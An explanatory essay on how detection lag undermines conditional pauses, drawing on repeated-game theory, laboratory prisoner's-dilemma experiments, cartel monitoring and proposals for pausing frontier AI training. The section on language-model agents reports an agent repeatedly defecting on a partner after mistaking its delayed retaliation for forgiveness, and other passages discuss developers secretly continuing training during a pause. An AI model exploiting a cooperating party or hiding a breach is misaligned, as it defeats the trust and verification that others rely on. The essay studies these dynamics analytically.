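# How Detection Lag Affects the Stability of Conditional Pause Commitments

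## Conditional pauses and the delays that decide whether they hold

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop an activity for as long as named rivals also stop. Naval powers made such commitments about battleships in the 1920s, nuclear powers made them about test explosions in the 1950s, and AI companies now discuss making them about training their most capable systems. These commitments appeal to parties that would lose ground by stopping alone. But a rival can agree to pause, continue in secret, and gain on everyone who kept the promise until someone detects the violation.

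A *breach* is a party's resumption of the paused activity, in secret or in the open. How much harm it does depends largely on how long the other side takes to respond. The other side needs months or years to obtain evidence it will act on (the *detection lag*), and then more time before its response takes effect (the *response delay*). The sum is the *total lag*. If a government learns of a hidden laboratory nine months after it opened, and needs three more months to restart its own program, the total lag is a year. During that year the breaching party has a *first-mover advantage*, which is whatever it gains by working while its rivals remain paused. Whether a pause can survive a given lag depends heavily on the size of that advantage. Under ordinary assumptions, the longest tolerable lag ranges from a few weeks to several years.

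### Waiting on danger and waiting on rivals

In debates about AI, some writers use "conditional pause" to mean a different promise, to stop when a danger sign appears. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic made such a promise in the first version of its scaling policy, which committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This kind of pause depends on a fact about the company's own model, which the company can test for itself, rather than on what competitors are secretly doing.

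Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The reason it gives in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The current policy therefore contains some commitments that apply only when the company has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes even closer to a conditional pause like the one for battleships. In it, the company says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

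Some proposals combine the two promises. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that whenever one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it and every other developer stops work on similar models. A danger sign starts the pause, but each developer then keeps to it on the understanding that the others are doing the same, and so has the same worry about cheating as any party to an arms agreement. Alaga and Schuett concede that by default nobody would monitor or enforce the scheme, so it would rest on goodwill unless developers accepted something like a whistleblower program or an outside auditor.

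Detection lag threatens the kind of promise that depends on what rivals do, and there is some demand for such promises. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow. In the standard model of the problem, however, a shared wish to slow down is not enough to make a pause hold.

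### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

That model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

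Put pausing in place of silence and racing in place of confession. One party's payoffs, per year, are then these:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party pauses** | c (mutual restraint) | s (left behind) |
| **Party races** | t (unanswered breach) | p (mutual racing) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when t > c > p > s. Racing yields t instead of c if the rival pauses, and p instead of s if the rival races. Each party therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get p when they would have preferred c. Anthropic describes the AI case in similar terms, saying that a developer that secretly kept going during a pause might end up in first place, which makes cheating very tempting.

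That argument covers a single choice, but during a pause each party can review its rival's conduct every month and decide again. Each can therefore threaten to pause only until evidence of a breach arrives and then race permanently, which game theorists call the grim strategy. John Nash described this strategy in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. He noted that if the game has no fixed last round, two players who both follow it are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching.

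The proviso about the last round matters for pauses with an end date. If both sides know that the pause expires in three years, nobody can punish a breach in the final month, so both race then. Since they will race in the final month whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to comply in the month before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, in practice, people in long games behave this way only in the last few rounds. With a detection lag, however, cheating is safe for a period at the end as long as the lag itself.

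### How long a lag restraint can bear

A threat to race later deters a party only if it cares about the future. Economists express how much it cares as a discount rate, r. With continuous discounting at 10% a year, a benefit one year away is worth about 90% of the same benefit today, and one ten years away is worth about 37%. A steady flow of c per year that lasts forever is worth c/r today, which is 30 when c = 3 and r = 0.1.

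We now compare keeping the promise with breaking it, when the rival follows the grim strategy and its response takes effect after a total lag of L years.

1. A party that keeps the promise earns c forever, worth c/r.
2. A party that breaks it earns t for L years and p from then on. This is worth [t(1 − e^(−rL)) + p·e^(−rL)]/r, where e^(−rL) is the weight that the party today puts on everything after the lag.
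3. Restraint pays if the value in step 1 is at least the value in step 2, which simplifies to e^(−rL) ≥ (t − c)/(t − p).
4. Taking logarithms gives the longest lag at which restraint still pays:

L ≤ (1/r) ln((t − p)/(t − c))

When c = 3, p = 1 and r = 10% a year, a party will keep its promise at any lag up to about 6.9 years if an unanswered breach yields 5. The limit falls to 13 months if the breach yields 20, and to 5 months if it yields 50.

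A rough calculation explains these numbers. A party that loses mutual restraint loses 2 a year forever, which is worth 20 today at a 10% discount rate. A breach that yields 50 a year earns 47 more than restraint, so it makes up that loss in about five months. When the prize is large, the tolerable lag is close to the present value of continued mutual restraint divided by the yearly gain from cheating, so doubling the gain roughly halves the lag.

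The discount rate matters as much as the prize, and it can include more than impatience. Nash also pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as a fixed rate of interest. A party that discounts at 10% a year, and also sees a 30% chance each year that the contest will end, should use r = 40%. All the tolerable lags then shrink to a quarter, so the 13 months become about three. This matters greatly in any race that the parties expect somebody to win soon, because losing cooperation in the 2040s means little to a government that thinks the race will be decided by 2030.

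The result also holds when time is divided into rounds. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, studied games in which news of each move may take up to K rounds to arrive. They split the game into K + 1 interleaved games, so that news of each move arrives before the next round of the same interleaved game. Each one then works like a game without lags, except that players discount the future more steeply. A player who puts weight δ on the next round of the original game puts weight δ^(K+1) on the next round of the interleaved game. With monthly rounds, a δ of 0.99 and a nine-month lag, that weight is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. This is just enough to sustain restraint when the prize is 20, as above, which requires at least 0.89, but not when the prize is 50, which requires 0.96.

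Fudenberg and colleagues concluded from this that cooperation survives observation lags if the players are patient enough, and they extended the result to lags with no upper bound and to news that occasionally never arrives. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) reaches a similar result for fixed delays that differ from one pair of players to another, but also gives an example in which delay leaves fewer equilibria over a range of discount rates. That example matters more for a pause, because nobody can ask a government to become more patient, so the lag has to fit under the limit set by the government's existing discount rate.

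The limit assumes that evidence is correct when it arrives and that the response to it is as harsh as possible. Under *partial observability*, where each side sees only incomplete or noisy signs of what the other does, there will also be false alarms, and a party that responds to every one by racing forever will soon end the pause. As for harshness, a party can always secure p by racing, so no response within the game can push its payoff lower, and the grim strategy already holds it there permanently. Any milder response, such as racing for a year and then offering to pause again, deters less, so the pause holds only if the lag is shorter. The formula therefore gives the longest lag at which a pause can hold, and only a penalty from outside the game, such as trade sanctions, could raise that limit.

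### When the gain cannot be undone

The analysis so far assumes that the injured party can end the cheat's advantage, so that both sides race on level terms once its response takes effect. This is about right for a secret price cut, but it may be quite wrong for a weapon or a decisive lead in a technology, because the party that gets there first may keep what it has won.

The key quantity is then the *breakout time*, which is how long a breach must continue before nobody can undo its gain. Subtracting the response delay gives the *response window*, the period within which the other side has to find the breach. If breakout takes twelve months and the response takes three, the window is nine months, and detection in month ten has no deterrent value, however solid the evidence.

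Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what deterrence requires in this setting, for two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. Let T be a party's total payoff from a breach that succeeds, C its total payoff from mutual restraint, and R its total payoff from the race that follows if the rival finds the breach in time. If the chance of a timely finding is q, a breach is a gamble worth qR + (1 − q)T. Restraint is worth at least as much when

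q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The fraction has the same form as the one in step 3. In both settings, a would-be cheat considers a weighted mix of the prize and the race. The weights come from discounting when the gain from cheating is temporary and from luck when it is permanent.

In Gan's worked example, T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. It is this low because the cheat stands to gain only 0.7 and to lose 1.5. Gan supposes that monitors have the same chance of finding a breach in every month it goes on. With a response window of twelve months, a 32% chance of timely detection then corresponds to an average wait of about 31 months, so monitors this slow can still deter a breach that takes a year.

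The payoffs here are illustrative, as Gan says, and the threshold rises quickly as the prize grows. The table compares the two conditions, using a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for the race throughout. The figures are yearly rates in the columns for temporary gains and totals in the columns for permanent gains.

| Payoff of an unanswered breach | Longest total lag if the gain is temporary, r = 10% | The same, r = 40% | Chance of a timely finding needed if the gain is permanent | Average time to a finding that gives this chance, 12-month window |
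|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 years | 1.7 years | 50% | 17 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 3.3 months | 89% | 5.3 months |
| 50 | 5 months | 1.3 months | 96% | 3.8 months |

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 cuts the tolerable lag for a temporary gain by a factor of about seventeen, but for a permanent gain it cuts the allowable average detection time by a factor of less than five. A party that profits from its breach month by month keeps whatever it earns before its rival responds, while one whose prize comes only at breakout loses all of it if its rival acts even a day earlier. Permanent gains may therefore still be deterrable if monitors have a long enough window to find the breach. With a one-month window, the 96% chance of detection in the bottom row would require monitors to find a breach in under ten days on average, and in Gan's model the window shrinks as the pause goes on.

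Detecting a violation is useless unless the injured party then responds, and Gan treats this as a separate requirement. After a timely finding, the country that kept its promise compares R, the payoff from restarting, with S, the payoff from continuing to wait while the other advances. Restarting wins back its share of control over the technology, but it also brings back the development costs and raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone. In the example, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. If the race were dangerous enough to make waiting the better choice, a rival could work that out in advance, and no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

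Deterrence in this sense is also much weaker than safety. At the 32% threshold, a rational rival has no reason to cheat, but a rival that miscalculates, or values the prize more than outsiders suppose, may cheat anyway and would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10%, a government would need about six times as many findings per month, which would shorten the average wait from 31 months to about five. The amount of monitoring a government needs therefore depends on how sure it is that it has read its rival's payoffs correctly.

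### Fear without temptation

All of this assumes that each party would rather race alone than have both pause. But a government that thinks the paused activity might kill its own citizens may prefer a mutual pause even to leading alone. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. Suppose a party gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. A party that breaks a mutual pause then gets 3 instead of 4 from the first day, so it has no temptation to do so, and the lag condition sets no limit on L.

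A conditional pause can still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a stag hunt is easy when the hunters move in turn, since the second can see the first going after the stag and will join in. Detection lag removes this advantage because each party has to act on what its rival was doing some months ago.

Suppose that breaches start at a rate of 2% a month, perhaps because new leaders take a different view of the danger or because an agency acts on its own. If the detection lag is L months and no evidence has arrived, any ongoing breach must have begun within the last L months. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.02L), which is about 2% for a lag of one month and about 16% for nine months.

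If x is this chance, a party that keeps pausing can expect 4(1 − x), and a party that races can expect 3(1 − x) + 2x. The two are equal when x is one third, which happens at a lag of about 20 months. Beyond that, even a party whose preferred outcome is a continued pause will leave it. Suspicion starts at zero and grows until the pause has lasted as long as the lag, then levels off. With a 30-month detection lag, the pause would collapse after about 20 months, possibly without anyone having cheated, and about 10 months before even a breach on the first day could be detected.

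The one-third threshold depends on the payoff from pausing alone. If that payoff is −10 instead of 0, as it might be for a party that expects to be conquered or ruined, the threshold drops to about 8%, which a lag of four months is enough to reach. This payoff dominates the fear condition but does not enter the temptation condition. Even with the milder payoff of 0, racing is what game theorists call risk-dominant, because a party that has no idea what its rival is doing, and so assumes even odds, expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from pausing.

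The 2% monthly rate can also change. The rival is making the same calculation, and may start to race because it suspects that the other side is about to. If mutual suspicion raises the rate to 4% a month, the tolerable lag falls from 20 months to 10. Gan cites Robert Jervis's 1978 account of this pattern, the security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off.

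Whether two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend entirely on how dangerous they believe it is to race alone. In Gan's example, a country that races alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a successful breach is worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for mutual restraint. If that risk rises above 34% and the other inputs stay the same, the breach is worth less than restraint. But a government cannot observe its rival's estimate of the risk, so one that has no interest in cheating may still have to plan for a rival that does.

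Monitors also need different evidence to deter a tempted rival than to reassure a frightened one. A fair chance of catching a breach can be enough for deterrence, but reassurance requires them to show that no breach is going on, which is harder. Anthropic draws a related distinction between detectability and verifiability. It considers even detectability, the lower standard, much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies, because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

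## Laboratory games with slow and fast reactions

The lag condition describes what a party that calculates perfectly would do. Economists have studied how people actually behave by paying students to play the prisoner's dilemma at different speeds. In these games, the time a player takes to respond to a partner's defection corresponds to the total lag, because the partner collects the prize until the player responds.

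### Slowing down the prisoner's dilemma

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for anonymous 60-second games. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, saw their partner's current choice on a screen, and earned points continuously. A minute of mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, worth 50 cents, while cooperating with a defector earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied, with 14 or 18 points a minute for defecting on a cooperator and 4 or 8 for mutual defection. Sessions of about ten students ran for 32 games, with a new random partner each time.

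In the continuous version, the median player answered a defection within 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the game. In another version, the experimenters split the minute into eight 7.5-second rounds and showed players their partner's choice only when a round ended, so a defection went unanswered for at least one round. The table gives the median share of time pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 practice games.

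| Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | Payoff for mutual defection | Cooperation with 0.6-second reactions | Cooperation with 7.5-second rounds | Lag at which cooperation should vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 18 seconds |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 14 seconds |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 5 seconds |

When a single round lasted the whole minute, the median was zero for all four sets of payoffs. The lag condition ranks the four sets in the same order as the table, with the first tolerating the longest lag. In the slower game, raising the prize for cheating reduced cooperation somewhat, but raising the payoff from mutual defection to 8 ended it altogether. Players then had only 2 points to lose if cooperation broke down. A pause is therefore fragile when the parties would lose little by racing, even if the prize for cheating is modest.

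Three further sessions used the payoffs in the second row and divided the minute into anything from 2 to 60 rounds. Cooperation never got started with 2 or 4 rounds, came close to the continuous level with 60, and fell almost in a straight line in between as the rounds got longer. Friedman and Oprea had predicted this with a formula. If x is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, y the payoff for mutual defection and τ the lag as a fraction of the game, the share of time spent cooperating should be

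1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

Setting this to zero gives the last column of the table.

The formula rests on an argument by the economist Roy Radner about why cooperation survives in a game with a known end. A player would do best to defect just before the partner does. A player who instead plans to cooperate to the last second, and to answer any defection after the lag τ, loses at most (x + y − 10)τ by comparison, however early or late the partner defects. With the second row's payoffs, that is 0.12 points at a lag of 1%, or about half a cent. A player loses far more, nearly 3 points, by defecting 30 seconds earlier than the partner would have. If people ignore a loss of half a cent, they can keep cooperating almost to the end. With 7.5-second rounds, a player can lose 1.5 points by holding out, and more people stop cooperating early.

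In the continuous game, players who ended cooperation typically did so with less than three seconds left. Pairs returned to mutual cooperation after 85% of defections that came before the last ten seconds. Because players could react quickly, they lost little by forgiving a defection and did not need the grim strategy.

The 7.5-second rounds are an imperfect stand-in for detection lag, because they limit how often players can act as well as how soon they learn what the other player did. In a real pause, a government can start cheating on any day, but the evidence takes months to reach its rival.

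### Games that end without warning

A government may also not know how long a pause will last. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) kept reaction speed constant and varied how games ended. Their 240 subjects, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games with different partners and could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Each player earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points a second and the cooperator lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment but lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

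In the 60-second games, the median player cooperated 84% of the time with a fixed end and 85% with a random one. In the 20-second games, the medians were 79% and 47%. The lag condition does not explain the drop to 47%. A random end after an average of 20 seconds gives a discount rate of 5% a second, so with these payoffs cooperation should survive a lag of nearly 14 seconds, and players who met a defector at the start took only about 1.6 seconds to stop cooperating.

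Cooperation required more trust in games with a random end than in games with a fixed end. Suppose that a player who always defects gains an average of π per second from a partner who cooperates until it reacts, and that the partner loses the same amount. If q is the chance that the partner is willing to cooperate, then cooperating is worth q − (1 − q)π and defecting is worth qπ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when q is at least π. Bigoni and colleagues estimated π at 0.14 in the 20-second games with a fixed end and 0.48 in those with a random end. The estimate is higher for the random-end games because some of them stopped within a few seconds, so the cooperator was losing points for most or all of the game. A player in those games needed to think that nearly half of the others would cooperate.

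A fifth group played games with the same irregular lengths, but knew each length in advance. Bigoni and colleagues compared the groups and concluded that unpredictability slowed the spread of cooperation more than the variation in length did. A pause that an outside event could end at any time may therefore be weaker than one would predict from its discount rate alone.

### A head start that lasts

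In both of these experiments, a victim could stop its losses by defecting too. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) uses a game in which the losses persist. Two players each choose when to enter a market, and neither can leave after entering. They earn most together if both wait until 40% of the game has passed. But whoever enters first gains at the other's expense, and a longer head start lowers the second player's rate of earnings for the rest of the game. In an example from the instructions in the *Supplement to "Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty"* (2017), a player who enters at second 10 earns 45 points and one who follows four seconds later earns 26. If both had waited until second 24, each would have earned about 36.

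To remove reaction time, the experimenters froze the clock for five seconds whenever somebody entered, which let the other player follow at the same instant of game time. Nearly everyone then waited for the 40% mark. Without the freeze, people took about half a second to react, and the experimenters changed how much that mattered by running the game at three speeds. Calford's summary, *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, gives the median entry times:

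| Length of game | Reaction time as a share of the game | Median entry |
|---|---|---|
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 30% of the way through |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 5% | at once |

Restraint weakened gradually as the lag grew, whereas standard theory implies that any lag should make both players enter immediately. In a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Calford (2016) explains the gradual decline with minimax regret, a rule by which people choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. A short lag limits how much a patient player can regret being second, so waiting looks safe. The rule also closely matches the cooperation rates in the Santa Cruz games.

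A lag of 5% eliminated restraint in the market game, while the formula for the prisoner's dilemma gives 79% cooperation at that lag with the second row's payoffs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games differ in other ways and ten seconds leaves little time to think. It fits the idea that restraint can survive less delay when moving first gives a lasting advantage. But players in the market game still saw each other's moves instantly, and only their responses were delayed.

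### Waiting for late evidence

The theory of delayed news is more developed. Fudenberg and colleagues constructed a strategy that splits a game into interleaved games, and in which players wait to respond even after they have evidence. With monthly rounds, the strategy works as follows.

1. The players fix a waiting time of N months, long enough that evidence about any month's conduct will almost certainly have reached everyone.
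2. They divide the calendar into N separate sequences. The first contains months 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on, the second contains months 2, N + 2, 2N + 2, and the others follow the same pattern.
3. In each month, a player considers only evidence about earlier months in the same sequence, and then does whatever it would have done in a game without lags.
4. A breach in month 1 therefore brings punishment in month N + 1, whether the evidence arrived after two weeks or just before the deadline.

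The wait keeps the players coordinated. If one punished as soon as it had evidence, another that had not yet seen the evidence could mistake the punishment for a new breach.

If every report arrives within a known maximum time, the strategy needs only the extra patience worked out earlier. If reports can take any length of time, N depends on the slow ones. For example, if evidence about a given month has a 20% chance of arriving in each later month, it takes five months on average, but players who want to be 95% sure of having it must wait 14. With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing and 20 for an unanswered breach, players can tolerate a five-month lag at discount rates up to about 27% a year, but a 14-month lag only at rates up to about 9.5%.

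Some reports will still miss the deadline. Fudenberg and colleagues handle these in two-player games by dividing play into blocks and arranging the payoffs so that late news about an earlier block never changes a player's best move in the current one. Their proof requires that evidence be nearly always correct when it arrives and have only a small chance of never arriving. Each report must also identify the period it refers to, and lags must be independent across periods.

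It is hard to believe that the chances of detecting a secret program are independent from month to month, since whatever hid a laboratory from satellites in March will probably hide it in April too. Inspectors who find the laboratory may also be unable to tell when it opened.

With more than two players, the theorem also requires that they exchange messages every period and that the messages travel much faster than the evidence. A player that has seen no evidence must also think that another player probably has. Otherwise, it could lie about its evidence with little risk of contradicting anyone.

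A permanent win causes a deeper difficulty, because the construction assumes that the same game is repeated every month. Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Games with Delays*, extended the construction to games whose state changes over time. They found guarantees hard to give when players discount the future, since play may take arbitrarily long to return to an earlier state. Their result instead covers players who care about something like their average payoff over an endless future, and who lose nothing from a lag of any finite length. After a breakout, play never returns to the earlier state, and a breach in one of the interleaved games would decide all the others.

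### Language models with delayed moves

A theorem of this kind shows that cooperation is possible despite delay, but not whether players will achieve it. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, tested this with AI agents. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, two language models from 2025, played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, making a decision every second. Each agent received 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting on a cooperator. The delay before a chosen move took effect ranged from 0 to 20 seconds, with ten trials at each setting. The prompts described the delay and told each agent to maximize its own reward, without suggesting that it exploit its partner.

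Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed. Instead, periods in which one agent exploited the other replaced the lost cooperation. In one trial with a five-second delay, an agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and chose to defect again. It had mistaken its partner's delayed response for forgiveness. A government could make the same mistake about a rival that has not yet seen the evidence.

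Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' habit of copying each other's moves. They had given the agents very agreeable personalities, so a defector soon returned to cooperation. Moderate delays led to chains of retaliation and counter-retaliation, which had less chance to form at long delays.

The length of the trials may explain much of this recovery. With a 20-second delay, an agent that decides in the first second to defect does so at about second 21. Its partner's retaliation takes effect at about second 42, and any response to that would come after the trial ends. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so the original defection had dropped out of view before the retaliation took effect. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that a very long lag would help a pause that lasts many times longer than the lag.

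A defection in this game became visible just as it began to benefit the defector, so the agents could never gain from a hidden breach. The experiment is therefore better evidence about response delay than about detection lag.

### From a minute to several years

The difference in timescale matters less than it seems to, because people appear to respond to the lag as a share of the game's length. In the market-entry game, which was run at three speeds, the same half-second lag had very different effects in a 10-second game and a 280-second one. On that basis, a 7.5-second lag in a one-minute game corresponds to a lag of four and a half months in a three-year pause.

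The size of the prize matters more. In these prisoner's dilemmas, a successful defector earned at most twice the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is close to the smallest prize considered earlier, 5 against 3, and far below 20 or 50. Friedman and Oprea's experiments did not test prizes as large as 20 or 50. If their formula still held, cooperation in a three-year pause would vanish at a lag of about ten months for a prize of 5, two and a half months for 20, and one month for 50. Even these figures assume that the defector's gain stops when the victim responds.

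Their explanation also depends on players ignoring small losses, which is easy when an afternoon's earnings average $17.50. A government may not ignore a loss that is equally small as a share of the total if it means giving up a military advantage. But larger stakes also make a collapse more damaging, so they could make cooperation either more or less likely.

The students also had practice, which two governments entering their first pause would lack. Bigoni and colleagues estimated by maximum likelihood that in the first six games in Bologna, between 25% and 41% of players followed strategies of constant defection, depending on the version. By the last five games, the share was 15% in the short games with a random end and 7% or less in the other three main versions. Pairs in the 60-second games with a fixed end also learned to cooperate for longer, with their final break coming about 18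 seconds before the end in the early games and about 7 seconds before it in the late ones.

Adding parties makes cooperation harder, but talking helps. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* describes ten-minute games in which four people decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Letting them adjust contributions continuously helped much less than it had in simpler games, apparently because they had trouble coordinating. When they could also talk, the median player contributed everything.

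## Price cartels and restraint under noisy evidence

The students in those experiments could be certain that a partner had defected, even when they learned it late, but parties to a real pause would often have to infer a breach from ambiguous signs. Economists have studied this problem most closely in price cartels, whose members agree to limit their sales to keep the price high. Each member can earn more by secretly selling extra at a discount. Because most countries outlaw cartels, no court will enforce the agreement, and the members have to catch and punish cheaters on their own.

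### Telling cheating from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that cartel members detect cheating mainly by watching for buyers who switch suppliers, because a secret discount is only worthwhile if it wins customers, and a firm cannot hide those. But some buyers switch even when no one is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. With a fair die, the probability of losing at least 20 is about 8%. At the same rate of losses, the probability falls to about 2% for 40 losses in 100 rounds, and 400 losses in 1,000 are practically impossible. The player therefore needs hundreds of rounds to be sure the die is unfair.

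Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before its rivals had reason to suspect it. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, of whom 90% normally stay with their supplier, the price-cutter could take extra business worth 5.4% of its own usual sales from each rival, or about 50% in all. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the limit would fall to about 29%. Countries that shared intelligence during a pause could similarly reduce how far a member could breach it before the others had reason to suspect, although one of the countries sharing intelligence may be the cheat, as Stigler warned about firms.

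Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 discounts and a 99.99% chance with 1,000. The same arithmetic would apply to the staff of a hidden laboratory if each person were equally likely to talk and did so independently. But some of what rivals hear will be false. Stigler observed that buyers often invent lower offers from rival sellers to get a discount, and an official who wants a pause to end would have a similar motive to exaggerate evidence of a breach.

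A cartel that detects cheating slowly can still survive by requiring less restraint from its members. Stigler advised setting the price only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it. The equivalent for a pause would be to limit the pace of work instead of stopping it completely, provided that the looser limit did reduce the gain from exceeding it.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

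Stigler explained how a cartel might detect cheating, but not how often it should act on a suspicion. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that see only the market price, which falls both when a firm oversells and when demand is weak. The firms follow a trigger strategy, in which they hold back output until the price drops below an agreed level, compete freely for a fixed number of weeks, and then hold back again.

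If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the price war well, no firm cheats. Price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. Every firm can work out that its rivals complied and that weak demand caused the low price, but each joins the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if the firms ignored low prices.

To illustrate the firms' trade-off, suppose two firms each earn 3 a month when both comply and 1 a month during a price war, and a firm earns 5 in any month it cheats. They watch an index that averages 100 when both comply and 90 when one cheats, with a standard deviation of 10.

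1. Let α be the chance that an honest month starts a war, and β the chance that a month of cheating does.
2. Let L be the total cost of a war to each party, compared with what it would otherwise have earned. A month of cheating gains 2 and raises the chance of war by β − α, so the war deters cheating if (β − α)L is at least 2.
3. Even if nobody cheats, false alarms cost each party αL a month on average. With the mildest war that deters, this comes to 2α/(β − α), or 2/(β/α − 1).

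The loss from noise therefore depends on how many times more likely an alarm is after cheating than after compliance. The table gives the results for three triggers, without discounting.

| War starts if the index falls below | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a continuing breach | Length of war needed | Average payoff per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 months | 2 months | 5.5 months | 2.1 |
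| 80 | 44 months | 6 months | 9 months | 2.7 |
| 70 | 62 years | 44 months | 50 months | 2.9 |

In this example, the detection lag ranges from two months to nearly four years with the same monitoring equipment, depending on how much evidence the parties demand before they act. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms, but more breaches go undetected, so the war has to be longer to deter them.

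Patient parties do best with the low trigger and the long war. At a discount rate of 40% a year, even a permanent war would not deter cheating at a trigger of 70, because the war is too unlikely to start. A trigger of 100 also fails, because half of all honest months would start a war, leaving too little cooperation for a cheat to lose. If the gain from cheating were 20 a month instead of 5, no trigger would work even at a discount rate of 10%. By contrast, with reliable evidence, the lag condition allowed the same parties a lag of 13 months.

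A government may find it harder than a railway or a chemical company to carry out the threat, because it would have to restart a dangerous program while believing its rival was probably innocent.

### Why faster reports can hurt

Learning of a breach sooner always helps when the evidence is reliable. But Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that partners with noisy evidence can sometimes cooperate better if they receive reports late and in batches.

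To see why, suppose monitors can tell only whether the index was below 90, which happens in 16% of honest months and 50% of cheating months. If they report monthly and one bad report starts a war, the parties earn 2.1 on average, as in the table. Now suppose they publish two months' reports together, and war starts only if both are bad. Two honest months both produce bad reports 2.5% of the time, and cheating in one of them raises this to 7.9%. The war has to last about 24 months to deter cheating, but false alarms happen about once every six and a half years instead of every six months, so the average payoff rises to 2.5.

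The improvement comes from using one threat of war to deter cheating in two months. This works only if the parties don't see the first report early. If it came out immediately and was good, each party would know that the two reports could no longer trigger a war, and could cheat in the second month without risk.

Batching would suit a pause whose monitors rely on ambiguous figures, such as a country's electricity use or its imports of computer chips. It would not help when an inspector discovers a hidden laboratory, because that evidence has little noise to average out. Batching also lengthens the detection lag, so it makes sense only if the response window is much longer than the reporting interval. The players in the delayed-response strategies also waited before acting, but they did so to make sure everyone had the same evidence.

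*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) reports a more extreme result for two firms that sell identical goods and adjust their output in response to a noisy price. As the firms react more often, the extra profit from collusion approaches zero.

In the index example, a party that breaches gains about a quarter as much before the next decision if the parties decide weekly instead of monthly. But a weekly average is about twice as noisy as a monthly one, so a breach is much harder to distinguish from chance. With a trigger two standard deviations below normal, cheating makes an alarm about seven times as likely when decisions are monthly, but only about three times as likely when they are weekly. The average payoff falls from 2.7 with monthly decisions to 2.0 with weekly ones. With daily decisions, cheating makes an alarm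 only 1.5 times as likely, and no war of any length would deter cheating at that trigger.

Once decisions are frequent enough, neither a better trigger nor payments between the firms can solve the problem. In a numerical example with 10% interest, Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculated that firms changing their output 100 times a year can raise their profits by at most about 1.5% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% for a perfect cartel.

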